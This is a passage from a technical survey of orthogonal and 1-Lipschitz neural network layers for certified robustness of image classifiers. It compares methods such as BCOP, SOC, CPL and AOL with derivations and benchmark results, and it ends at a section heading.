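A third formula, θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), sets every singular value of θ to 1 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. The result is the orthogonal matrix nearest to θ. Björck's algorithm approaches the same matrix using only multiplications, by repeatedly replacing θ with θ(I + ½(I − θᵀθ)). Brau and colleagues note that Parseval networks use the same update, but here the layer runs it during every forward pass. Anil and colleagues found that two or three repetitions were enough during training, with 15 or more at the end to enforce the constraint tightly. The formula can produce any orthogonal matrix, but to get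 from a rotation to a reflection, θ has to pass through a singular matrix, where the formula is undefined.

The fourth formula is the block reflector,

I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ,

where θ has fewer columns than rows. The matrix θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of θ span. Subtracting this projection twice reverses that part of the vector and leaves the perpendicular part alone. If θ were square and invertible, the result would be −I whatever its entries, and the layer would have nothing to learn. In two dimensions, a θ with one column gives every mirror reflection and no rotation, the reverse of what the exponential and the Cayley transform give.

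### Why convolutions are harder

Image classifiers consist largely of convolutions, which apply one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. Each position holds a vector with one number per channel. Written as a matrix, a convolution with 32 channels on a 32 by 32 image has more than a billion entries, but a 3 by 3 kernel has only 9,216 weights. Inverting or exponentiating the full matrix directly is impractical, and the result would generally correspond to a kernel as large as the image.

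A convolution with an orthogonal kernel can still change distances, because neighbouring outputs are computed from overlapping sets of pixels. For example, on a single row of pixels with one channel, the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) has length 1, but it multiplies a constant row by √2 and turns a row that alternates between 1 and −1 into zeros.

With a kernel (a, b), the squared length of the output is (a² + b²) times that of the input, plus 2ab times the sum of the products of neighbouring pixels. To preserve every length, the kernel must satisfy a² + b² = 1 and ab = 0, so one weight is zero and the other is 1 or −1. Hu and colleagues prove the two-dimensional equivalent for one channel and circular padding, where the image wraps around at its edges. If the kernel is small relative to the image, the only convolutions that preserve lengths are shifts, possibly with a change of sign. An orthogonal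 convolution that does more than shift the image or change its sign has to mix channels.

The edges of the image cause another difficulty. Most networks surround the image with zeros, but Li, Haque and colleagues show that an orthogonal convolution with this zero padding must have a kernel of size 1. Take a one-dimensional kernel of matrices A₋ₖ, …, A₀, …, Aₖ, each of which maps the channels of one pixel to the channels of another. In the middle of the image, orthogonality requires the sum of all the AᵢAᵢᵀ to equal I. At the left edge only the terms from A₀ to Aₖ remain, and at the right edge only those from A₋ₖ to A₀. Each of these sums must also equal I. Adding the two edge conditions and subtracting the middle one leaves A₀A₀ᵀ = I, so all the other matrices are zero. Circular padding removes this restriction, but it treats pixels at the left and right edges as neighbours.

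### BCOP: a kernel built from two-pixel pieces

The same 2019 paper by Li, Haque and colleagues introduced the block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP), which builds a large orthogonal kernel from pieces that cover only two pixels. Each piece has the form [P, I − P], where P is a projector, meaning a symmetric matrix with P² = P. The output at a pixel is the P part of that pixel's channel vector plus the remaining part of its neighbour's. Every channel vector splits into two perpendicular parts that go to different pixels, and the total squared length stays the same. For instance, if P keeps only the first of two channels, the piece leaves that channel in place and shifts the other by one pixel.

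For a k by k kernel, BCOP combines k − 1 vertical pieces, k − 1 horizontal pieces and an orthogonal matrix H that mixes the channels:

W = H □ [P₁; I − P₁] □ [Q₁, I − Q₁] □ … □ [Pₖ₋₁; I − Pₖ₋₁] □ [Qₖ₋₁, I − Qₖ₋₁].

The semicolon marks a vertical piece, and □ combines two kernels into one that has the same effect as applying them in turn. Björck's algorithm produces H and, for each projector P, a matrix R with orthonormal columns, from which P = RRᵀ. A 3 by 3 kernel needs five matrices from this algorithm.

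The rank of a projector is a whole number, so gradual training cannot change it. The set of orthogonal convolutions is therefore split into disconnected pieces. For 2 by 2 kernels with c channels there are at least 2(c + 1)² pieces, or 2,178 for 32 channels. BCOP fixes every projector's rank at half the number of channels. Li, Haque and colleagues proved that a BCOP layer with 2c channels can reproduce any layer of the form above with c channels, whatever the ranks of its projectors. Doubling the channels quadruples the number of parameters.

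BCOP still cannot represent some orthogonal kernels. In any 2 by 2 BCOP kernel, the two matrices in the top row satisfy A₁A₂ᵀ = 0, and the paper gives an orthogonal kernel that violates this condition. The omission looks minor, though, because that kernel consists of the same kind of pieces in the opposite order, horizontal before vertical, and two BCOP layers in a row can reproduce it.

During training, the layer has to rebuild the kernel for every batch. On one GPU, a training step took 0.138 seconds with BCOP and 0.041 seconds with ordinary convolutions. After training, the kernel can be stored and applied as an ordinary convolution with circular padding.

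### Cayley convolutions: one small matrix per frequency

Trockman and Kolter apply the Cayley transform to the whole convolution in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021). Doing this directly for 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image would require inverting a matrix with 65,536 rows. The Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, and a circular convolution acts on each frequency separately, so the large matrix splits into 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64.

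The layer first takes the Fourier transforms of its input and its kernel. At each frequency, the transformed kernel is a small complex matrix θ̂, from which the layer forms A = θ̂ − θ̂*, where θ̂* is the conjugate transpose of θ̂. It multiplies the input's component at that frequency by (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, then transforms the result back into an image. This matrix preserves lengths, as does the Fourier transform when suitably scaled, so the whole layer does too. In Trockman and Kolter's tests on layers that did not reduce the number of channels, the ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001.

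Because it uses the Cayley transform, the layer cannot represent a convolution with an eigenvalue of −1. On a 32-pixel-wide image, this rules out even a circular shift by one pixel, because the shift reverses the sign of a row that alternates between 1 and −1. Multiplying the transform by a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s would let the layer represent the missing convolutions, but training cannot adjust the signs gradually. Trockman and Kolter tried random signs and saw no improvement, which suggests that the restriction does little harm.

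For an n by n image with c channels, the n² inversions take time proportional to n²c³, compared with c³ for orthogonalizing a BCOP kernel. A GPU can do the inversions in parallel, and in practice the layer took between half and four times as long as BCOP. Larger kernels need no extra computation, because the transform works at the full size of the image whatever the kernel size. The matrices for all frequencies can be stored after training, but they contain n²c² numbers, about 4.2 million in the example, compared with 36,864 for a 3 by 3 kernel. Each use of the layer still needs a forward and an inverse Fourier transform, as Brau and colleagues note.

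### SOC: the exponential of a convolution

Skew orthogonal convolution, or SOC, the method of *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), uses the exponential and needs no inverse. It starts with a free kernel M, flips it in both directions, swaps its input and output channels, and subtracts the result from M. For a row of pixels with one channel, M = (a, b, c) becomes L = (a − c, 0, c − a). Each pixel then affects its right-hand neighbour with the opposite sign to the neighbour's effect on it, so the matrix of the convolution is skew-symmetric. The layer's output for an image X is

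X + L⋆X + L⋆L⋆X/2! + L⋆L⋆L⋆X/3! + …,

where ⋆ stands for convolution. This is the exponential of the large matrix applied to X, computed without ever writing the matrix down.

The layer computes only the first six terms of the series during training and the first 12 afterwards, which takes five and 11 convolutions respectively. With 12 terms, the truncation error is at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per layer. The series converges quickly because the layer rescales L to a spectral norm of at most 2.1 for a 3 by 3 kernel.

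SOC can use zero padding with larger kernels because the result that zero-padded orthogonal kernels have size 1 applies only to layers that use one fixed kernel everywhere. L is such a layer, but it is not orthogonal. SOC gets an orthogonal layer by taking the exponential of L, which treats pixels near the edge differently from those in the middle, so no single kernel describes it.

An SOC layer is the exponential of a real skew-symmetric matrix, so it has determinant 1 and cannot be a reflection. The limit on the norm of L also keeps its eigenvalues, which are imaginary, to a size of at most 2.1, so the layer cannot rotate any direction by more than 2.1 radians, or about 120°. Singla and Feizi's 2021 paper proves that the exponential of any skew-symmetric matrix is also the exponential of one with norm at most π, but that matrix may not be a convolution, or may need a much larger kernel.

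The layer also has no compact kernel to store after training, so it repeats its 11 convolutions for every image, whereas a BCOP layer needs only one. In training, ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate image from each of the five convolutions, though Singla and Feizi later found a faster way to approximate the gradient of the weights.

### LOT and BRO: other formulas in the Fourier domain

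Any formula that makes a matrix orthogonal can replace the Cayley transform at each frequency. LOT, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses θ̂(θ̂*θ̂)^(−1/2), the orthogonal matrix nearest to θ̂. Unlike the Cayley transform, this formula can produce every orthogonal convolution, because it leaves the free kernel unchanged if the kernel already describes one. But it requires computing an inverse matrix square root at every frequency. According to Hu and colleagues, the overhead of this step led to a later replacement based on the Cholesky decomposition, a faster way to factor a matrix.

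The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer of Lai and colleagues (2025) is the building block of BRONet, one of the strongest recent certified classifiers. At each frequency, it uses the matrix I − 2θ̂(θ̂*θ̂)⁻¹θ̂*. If θ̂ has m columns, the layer inverts an m by m matrix instead of a c by c one and needs no square root.

In exchange, a BRO layer can represent only convolutions that are their own inverse, because applying a block reflector twice restores the original vector. This excludes a shift by one pixel and a rotation of two channels by 90°. Every block reflector also has an eigenvalue of −1, which no Cayley transform has, so the two methods have no orthogonal matrix in common. Good networks exist with either layer, so a layer evidently does not need to represent every orthogonal convolution to be useful. This may be partly because a network applies many layers. In the plane, two successive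 reflections can produce any rotation, although a network usually has an activation between them.

Hu and colleagues report that LOT and BRO both use zero padding. A Fourier-based layer can surround the image with zeros before the transform, so that pixels near one edge are next to zeros instead of pixels from the opposite edge. The convolution on the enlarged image is still orthogonal. If the layer then crops the result to the original size, it remains 1-Lipschitz but loses whatever the convolution moved into the border.

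The table compares the five layers for c channels, k by k kernels and n by n images, where n includes any padding. A hat marks a Fourier transform, and m is the number of columns in BRO's free matrix.

| Layer | Formula | Padding | Orthogonal maps out of reach | Weights stored after training | Time to build or apply | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | H □ [P₁; I − P₁] □ [Q₁, I − Q₁] □ … | Circular | Kernels larger than k by k, and some of that size | Yes, as an ordinary kernel | 2k − 1 orthogonalizations, order c³ | k²c² numbers for the finished kernel |
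| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with A = θ̂ − θ̂* | Circular | All with an eigenvalue of −1 | Yes, per frequency | n² inverses, order n²c³ | n²c² numbers |
| SOC | X + L⋆X + L⋆L⋆X/2! + … | Zero | Determinant −1; rotations beyond about 120° | No, the series runs each time | 5 convolutions in training, 11 afterwards | k²c² numbers, plus intermediate images in training |
| LOT | θ̂(θ̂*θ̂)^(−1/2) | Zero | None whose kernel fits the free kernel | Yes, per frequency | n² inverse square roots, order n²c³ | n²c² numbers |
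| BRO | I − 2θ̂(θ̂*θ̂)⁻¹θ̂* | Zero | All that are not their own inverse | Yes, per frequency | n² inverses of size m, order n²c²m in total | n²c² numbers |

### Strides, shortcuts and normalization

Many convolutions in image classifiers also need replacing because they use a stride of 2, computing an output only at every second position and discarding information. Distance-preserving networks usually use invertible downsampling instead, which turns each 2 by 2 block of pixels into a single pixel with four times as many channels. This preserves all distances because it only rearranges numbers. An orthogonal convolution can then follow.

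Li, Haque and colleagues leave out batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using statistics of the training data, because it can stretch distances. They also leave out residual connections, which add a layer's input x to its output f(x), because the sum can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 even if f has constant 1. The average (x + f(x))/2 then has a constant of at most 1, but it preserves the length of every change in x only if f always responds with exactly the same change, which means f can only add a constant. Trockman and Kolter accept some loss of gradient and use a weighted average with a learned weight. They could not improve certified accuracy with residual networks, though these networks did better against actual attacks.

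### How the layers perform as networks get deeper

Preserving gradients should matter most in deep networks. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* tested this by training networks of 5 to 40 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using either BCOP or SOC with MaxMin activations, and measuring certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

| Convolutional layers | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
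|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | BCOP | 74.35% | 58.01% | 96 |
| 5 | SOC | 75.78% | 59.16% | 31 |
| 20 | BCOP | 69.84% | 52.10% | 170 |
| 20 | SOC | 76.43% | 61.92% | 77 |
| 40 | BCOP | 60.17% | 38.87% | 295 |
| 40 | SOC | 71.63% | 54.36% | 145 |

SOC improved with depth up to about 20 layers and then declined, while BCOP lost 19 points of certified accuracy between 5 and 40 layers. Both methods aim to preserve gradient norms, so attenuation alone does not explain the difference. Two possible causes are that BCOP has no bound on its approximation error and that it covers a different set of convolutions, but the experiment does not separate them. Even with SOC, preserving gradients did not make a 40-layer network better than a 5-layer one.

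SOC and BCOP layers are both much slower to train than ordinary convolutions. In a standard ResNet-18, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 13 seconds with ordinary convolutions, 111 with SOC and 128 with BCOP. In the larger ResNet-50, an epoch took 39 seconds with ordinary convolutions and 585 with SOC, while BCOP ran out of memory on the same GPU.

Orthogonality brings a smaller advantage in shallow networks. In a network with four convolutional layers, Li, Haque and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 58.3% with BCOP and 53.6% with spectral normalization. When Trockman and Kolter trained the same design with a different procedure, spectral normalization reached 55.7%, BCOP 58.3% and their Cayley layer 59.2%. A simpler method, which orthogonalizes the reshaped kernel and scales it down so that the convolution is at most 1-Lipschitz, reached 57.5% without preserving gradients. Trockman and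 Kolter suggest that controlling the Lipschitz constant may matter more than orthogonality, and that orthogonal layers may show their full advantage only in deeper networks than theirs.

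## Can layers be bounded without being orthogonal?

Most orthogonal layers are slow to train, and orthogonality is a stricter condition than necessary. The margin certificate only requires each layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Other designs guarantee this bound without forcing every singular value to equal 1. Their certificates are equally valid, but these designs risk the shrinkage that orthogonal layers prevent.

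### AOL: dividing the columns

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, introduced the almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer. It starts from an unconstrained matrix P and computes

f(x) = PDx + b, with Dᵢᵢ = 1/√(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ),

where D is diagonal. The entry of PᵀP in row i and column j is the inner product of columns i and j of P. The layer therefore divides each column by the square root of a sum: the column's squared length plus the sizes of its inner products with all the other columns.

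To see why the result never stretches a vector v, let M = PᵀP and w = Dv. Then

‖PDv‖² = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|(wᵢ² + wⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ (Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|)wᵢ² ≤ ‖v‖².

The first inequality uses 2ab ≤ a² + b². The next step uses the symmetry of M, and the last one follows from the definition of D.

For example, the matrix P = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] has singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62. Here PᵀP = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], with row sums 2 and 3, so the layer divides the first column of P by √2 and the second by √3. The rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and about 0.41, so it preserves the length of vectors in one direction and shrinks those in the perpendicular direction to about two fifths of their length. Spectral normalization, which divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, would give singular values of 1 and about 0.38.

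AOL does not always reach the limit of 1. For example, if P consists of three unit columns in the plane at 120° to one another, both its singular values are √1.5. Spectral normalization scales both to 1, while AOL divides every column by √2, which reduces both to 0.87. If the columns are orthogonal, AOL only adjusts their lengths, and the result preserves all distances.

For a convolution, an AOL layer computes one factor per input channel by convolving the kernel with itself. This computation does not depend on the image size, and the bound holds for any 1-Lipschitz padding. After training, the factors can be multiplied into the kernel, and the layer then runs as fast as an ordinary convolution.

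### CPL: subtracting a gradient

An ordinary residual connection can double distances. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid this by subtracting a term of a particular form. Their convex potential layer (CPL) computes

z = x − h · Wᵀσ(Wx + b), with h = 2/‖W‖²,

where σ is usually ReLU and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The subtracted term is a gradient step on a convex function, and such a step never moves two points further apart unless it is too long.

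The bound also follows directly from the property of ReLU behind LipSDP. Let two inputs differ by d, let u = Wd, and let v be the resulting change in the ReLU's output, so that vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0 for every unit. The layer's output then changes by d − hWᵀv, and

‖d − hWᵀv‖² = ‖d‖² − 2h u·v + h²‖Wᵀv‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 2h(u·v − ‖v‖²) ≤ ‖d‖².

The first inequality holds because ‖Wᵀv‖ ≤ ‖W‖‖v‖ and h‖W‖² = 2.

For a single input with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. An ordinary stack of ReLU layers with weight matrices of norm 1 cannot represent this function.

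The residual form also treats weak directions differently from spectral normalization. For W = diag(1, 0.1), spectral normalization shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth of its value. A CPL layer with both ReLUs active multiplies the coordinates by −1 and 0.98, so it nearly preserves all lengths. But CPL can also lose information. For W = diag(1, 0.707), with both ReLUs active, it multiplies the second coordinate by almost zero.

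CPL needs the spectral norm of W, which it estimates by power iteration. This method multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ in turn, rescaling it each time, so the vector turns towards the direction W stretches most. For the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and the starting vector (1, 0), the first three estimates of the norm are 1, 1.581 and 1.617, and the true value is 1.618. The estimates approach the norm from below, so stopping too early underestimates it and can make the certificate invalid. Weights change little between training steps, so Meunier and colleagues reuse the vector from the previous step and run only one iteration per step. After training, they run 100 iterations for each layer.

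They trained CPL networks of up to 1,000 layers without normalization tricks or gradient clipping. Their largest network in the main CIFAR-10 tests had 78.5% clean accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A 20-layer SOC network that they trained for comparison reached 78.0% and 62.7%.

### SLL: one condition for both forms

AOL and CPL turn out to be two uses of the same inequality. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, consider a diagonal matrix T with positive entries for which

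‖Wa‖² ≤ Σᵢ Tᵢaᵢ²

for every vector a. They prove that any such T gives two 1-Lipschitz layers, one linear and one residual:

WT^(−1/2)x + b and x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b).

The linear case follows by setting a = T^(−1/2)x. The residual case follows from the CPL calculation, with each unit's term weighted by 1/Tᵢ. If every Tᵢ is ‖W‖², the linear layer is spectral normalization and the residual layer is CPL with W written transposed. If Tᵢ is AOL's row sum, the linear layer is AOL and the residual layer is new.

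Their SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) is this new residual layer with extra learned numbers qᵢ > 0:

Tᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ.

The AOL proof still works with 2|wᵢwⱼ| ≤ (qⱼ/qᵢ)wᵢ² + (qᵢ/qⱼ)wⱼ² in place of 2|wᵢwⱼ| ≤ wᵢ² + wⱼ². For the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]], equal values of q give T = (2, 3). With q = (1, 1.618), both entries of T are 2.618, the square of the matrix's spectral norm, and SLL becomes CPL.

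Araujo and colleagues expected the extra numbers to make the layer more expressive. But Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) point out in the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* that these numbers add no freedom, because rescaling the columns of W and the entries of b has the same effect. The accuracies in the original SLL paper were also wrong because of an implementation error, and Araujo and colleagues later added an erratum.

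### Sandwich layers: two matrices under one constraint

Wang and Manchester (2023) place the activation between two matrices and constrain the pair together. In its simplest form, their Sandwich layer is

l(x) = √2 · Aᵀ ReLU(√2 · Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

A version of the Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters. The original formula also contains a diagonal scaling, but for ReLU this scaling only changes b.

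For the bound, let d again be the difference between two inputs and v the change after the ReLU. The constraint gives 2‖Aᵀv‖² = 2‖v‖² − 2‖Bᵀv‖², and the ReLU property gives ‖v‖² ≤ √2 d·Bᵀv. Together they imply

‖√2Aᵀv‖² ≤ 2√2 d·Bᵀv − 2‖Bᵀv‖² = ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2Bᵀv‖² ≤ ‖d‖².

The weight matrices √2Aᵀ and √2B can each have a norm of √2, so the product bound for the layer can be 2 even though its true Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Norms this large allow the layer to compute the absolute value in the usual way. Setting √2A = (1, 1)ᵀ and √2B = (1, −1)ᵀ satisfies the constraint and gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

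Sandwich layers were hard to train in the one test that Prach and colleagues describe. In a small convolutional network, the gradient norm fell from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first, so they left the method out of their main comparison. A convolutional Sandwich layer also needs two Fourier transforms and two inverse Fourier transforms.

### Leaving the weights free

GloRo networks do not constrain their layers. During training, power iteration estimates each layer's spectral norm, and the product of these estimates enters the loss through an extra output class for inputs that the network cannot certify. As in Lipschitz-margin training, scaling up the scores therefore does not help by itself.

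This lets a designer keep ordinary linear and convolutional layers, but the method depends on its particular loss. Prach and Lampert consider this dependence a drawback, because a layer with a built-in bound works with any loss and optimizer. They also describe an intermediate method, by Gouk and colleagues, that scales down any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit after each update.

Local Lipschitz bounds also leave the weights unconstrained, but they need much more computation at test time. Araujo and colleagues timed how long it took to certify the validation images of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The local method of Huang and colleagues took 41 minutes on four GPUs, while Araujo and colleagues' largest SLL network took 8 seconds.

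### The layers under equal budgets

Published results for these layers are hard to compare because the networks differ so much in size and training. The largest AOL network had 136 million parameters and the largest CPL network 236 million, while a well-known SOC network had 24 million. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach and colleagues removed most of these differences by putting seven kinds of layer into the same convolutional design, with the same MaxMin activations, loss and optimizer, and training every network for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one GPU.

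Giving every network the same training time makes the comparison account for speed, since slower layers and larger networks complete fewer epochs (passes through the training images). In two hours on CIFAR-10, a medium-sized network with about 25 million parameters could train for 522 epochs with CPL, 201 with SOC and 11 with LOT. For most combinations of layer, size and dataset, the researchers tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay in two-hour runs and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on held-out training images.

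The table gives certified accuracy (%) at radius 36/255 for the best network size in each case. The last three columns are for 24 hours of training. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Imagenette contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes at 256 by 256 pixels.

| Layer | Orthogonal | CIFAR-10, 2 hours | CIFAR-10, 24 hours | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
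| SOC | Yes | 60.3 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | No | 61.6 | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | Yes | 59.6 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | No | 59.8 | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | No | 57.9 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | Yes | 57.9 | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | Yes | 58.1 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

Orthogonality does not predict how the layers rank. SOC and CPL lead on CIFAR-10 after 24 hours of training, but only SOC is orthogonal. Cayley layers are exactly orthogonal and come last there. CPL leads after two hours, when its speed matters most, and SOC overtakes it in the longer runs.

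On Imagenette, the three best layers are CPL, BCOP and AOL. The computation needed to constrain their weights grows little or not at all with image size, which helps on larger images. But a radius of 36/255 is tiny at that resolution, so the high percentages do not mean that these networks resist larger changes than the CIFAR-10 networks do.

Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it achieves high certified accuracy while using little time and memory. They suggest SOC where computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where the finished network must run quickly. But CPL was sensitive to its initial weights, and one of its CIFAR-100 networks failed with numerical errors in both longer runs. The rankings also cover a single radius and one basic design, which varied only in width.

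The comparison predates the BRO layer of 2025 and LipNeXt, in which the optimizer updates the orthogonal matrices directly. In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues still refer readers to the comparison and decline to rank the layers. They argue that the best choice depends on the available memory and computation, the architecture and the target radius.

### Why some layers train better

Prach and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how easily a layer can act as the identity, passing its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC contain the input as a separate term. AOL and LOT do not, but they start training near the identity, while BCOP and Cayley do neither. The researchers suggest that when MaxMin alternates with layers far from the identity, the values for different images grow more alike and the final scores are close together.

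The table only partly supports this. LOT certified more images than SLL on all three small-image datasets, and AOL did better than SLL on every dataset except CIFAR-10. A direct test would vary the initialization of a single layer type, but Prach and colleagues leave that to future work. They saw no evidence that AOL, CPL or SLL suffered from vanishing gradients, even though none of these layers has to preserve gradient norms.

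One possible reason is that the layers become almost orthogonal during training. AOL divides overlapping columns by a larger number, which reduces the range of the outputs and makes wide margins harder to reach, so lowering the loss favours orthogonal columns. Araujo and colleagues also prove that, among all diagonal rescalings that satisfy a condition called diagonal dominance, AOL's brings the matrix closest to orthogonality. This condition is stricter than the 1-Lipschitz bound requires, which is why spectral normalization could do better on the three columns at 120°.

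Prach and Lampert checked how close a trained AOL convolution was to orthogonal by computing JᵀJ, where J is the layer's Jacobian. This product is the identity matrix for an orthogonal layer. In the part they examined, most diagonal entries were close to 1 and most off-diagonal entries were very close to 0. In a second network, a few pairs of columns were clearly not orthogonal, but the corresponding layer of an ordinarily trained network was much further from orthogonal.

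But Prach and Lampert initialized their layers either as the identity or with orthogonal columns. Their measurements show that training kept the layers nearly orthogonal, but not whether training would make them nearly orthogonal from a different initialization.

Hu and colleagues write that CPL and SLL layers also end training nearly orthogonal. This can mean that the layers do little, since a residual layer that subtracts almost nothing is close to the identity, which is orthogonal. Meunier and colleagues suspect that the true Lipschitz constant of their CPL networks is below 1, which would make their certified radii smaller than necessary. Their smallest CPL network and a ten-layer SOC network had certified accuracies of 62.3% and 62.0% at radius 36/255, but the CPL network was more than ten points more accurate under a ten-step gradient attack at radius 0.8. This fits their explanation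 but does not measure the constant.

### Which functions can these networks represent?

Bounding every layer might exclude useful functions, even ones that are 1-Lipschitz. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with one output can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, if the constraint on the weights uses the l∞ norm.

The proof relies on two properties of the family of functions. First, the family contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its functions, since sorting computes both. Second, for any two inputs and any two target values no further apart than the inputs, some function in the family takes those values at the two inputs, respectively. The conclusion then follows from a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation.

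Brau and colleagues note that the result does not transfer immediately to the l2 norm. One obstacle is that a network computing the maximum of f and g has to carry both values. In the l∞ norm, the pair changes only as much as whichever value changes more, so it is still 1-Lipschitz. Luo and colleagues prove that the squares of the constants add in the l2 norm, so the pair can have a constant of √2 even though the maximum itself has a constant of at most 1.

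Residual networks avoid the problem in another way. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on such a set. The earlier proof that gradient-preserving ReLU networks must be linear covers only layers without a residual term, so it does not apply to them. A single CPL layer is still limited. For example, it cannot rotate the plane by 90°, because its Jacobian is always symmetric.

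No comparable theorem is known for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier with ten scores. Approximating each score with a separate 1-Lipschitz network does not guarantee that the whole classifier is 1-Lipschitz, because the ten scores together can have a Lipschitz constant of up to √10. Bounding each score separately still gives a certificate, but the certified radius is then the margin divided by 2 instead of √2.

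These theorems allow networks of any size and do not show that training will find the right weights. Prach and colleagues believe that all seven layers in their comparison have similar expressive power and would reach similar accuracy if trained to convergence. In practice, the training loss falls only logarithmically with the number of epochs. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) also describes fitting the training data as harder for these networks than generalizing to new images. On CIFAR-10, extending training from 2 to 24 hours raised the best certified accuracy of every layer type by 3 to 6 points.

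## What was gained by changing the last layer, the activation and the pooling?

SOC, AOL, CPL and similar methods all concern a network's middle layers. In 2022, two papers kept SOC convolutions there and changed other parts of the network. At ICLR, Singla and colleagues dropped the requirement that the last layer be orthogonal, gave the activation a learned angle and added a term to the loss that rewards wide margins. At NeurIPS, Singla and Feizi replaced the last layer with a small neural network, used a different pooling method and found a way to compute SOC's gradients with less computation.

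Both papers tested their changes on LipConvnet, a family of networks. A first SOC layer expands the three colour values of each pixel to 32 channels. Each of five blocks of SOC layers then halves the height and width and doubles the channels, turning each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, its features. The last layer turns the features into scores. LipConvnet-5 has one SOC layer per block and LipConvnet-40 has eight. Both papers give a single figure for each network, so a difference of less than a point at one depth may be chance.

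### Last-layer normalization

The last layer has one row of weights per class. Class A's score for an image x is w_A · g(x) + b_A, where w_A is the row for A, b_A is its bias and g(x) are the image's features. In an orthogonal last layer, every row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Training can then change a row only by turning it, and the other rows have to turn too. Singla and colleagues argue that learning about one class therefore disturbs what the layer has learned about the rest, and that the problem grows with the number of classes.

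Their certificate does without the right angles and needs only a 1-Lipschitz g. When the image changes by δ, the gap between the scores of A and B changes by at most

|(w_A − w_B) · (g(x + δ) − g(x))| ≤ ‖w_A − w_B‖ · ‖δ‖.

A therefore stays ahead of B under every change shorter than

(s_A − s_B) / ‖w_A − w_B‖,

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. The certified radius is the smallest of these values over all rivals B.

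For two rows of length 1 at an angle φ, the denominator is 2 sin(φ/2). This is √2 for orthogonal rows, as in the ordinary margin certificate, 1 for rows 60° apart, and 2 for opposite rows. The class that limits the radius is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose A scores 0.3, B scores −0.2 with a row orthogonal to A's, and C scores −0.3 with a row opposite to A's. The radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35 against B but only 0.6/2 = 0.3 against C.

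A smaller denominator does not by itself increase the radius, because the score gap changes too. With equal biases, the gap is the length of w_A − w_B times the component of the features in that direction. If that component is 0.3, orthogonal rows give a gap of 0.42 and a radius of 0.42/√2 = 0.3. Turning the two rows evenly towards each other until they are 60° apart reduces the gap to 0.3 and the denominator to 1, so the radius is still 0.3. The radius is the distance in feature space from g(x) to the plane where the two scores are equal. Removing the orthogonality constraint therefore helps only if training can find a better arrangement of these planes. With orthogonal rows, w_A − w_B and w_A − w_C always meet at 60°, so the directions can only be rotated together.

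Long rows in the last layer's weight matrix don't shrink the radius directly, but they let training lower the loss without moving the features away from the boundaries. When Singla and colleagues did not constrain the rows, the rows often grew long and the certificates were small. Last-layer normalization (LLN) therefore divides each row by its length before computing the scores, leaving its direction free to change.

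On CIFAR-100, LLN raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 3.8 to 4.7 points in networks of up to 35 layers, and by 1.7 points at 40 layers. For LipConvnet-15, certified accuracy rose from 28.81% to 33.52% and clean accuracy from 42.92% to 47.72%. On CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes, certified accuracy at the same radius changed by between −0.4 and +1.0 points in networks of up to 35 layers. These results fit the argument about the number of classes, but they don't show whether orthogonality hurts by coupling the updates or by restricting the final arrangement.

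### Activations that fold along a learned line

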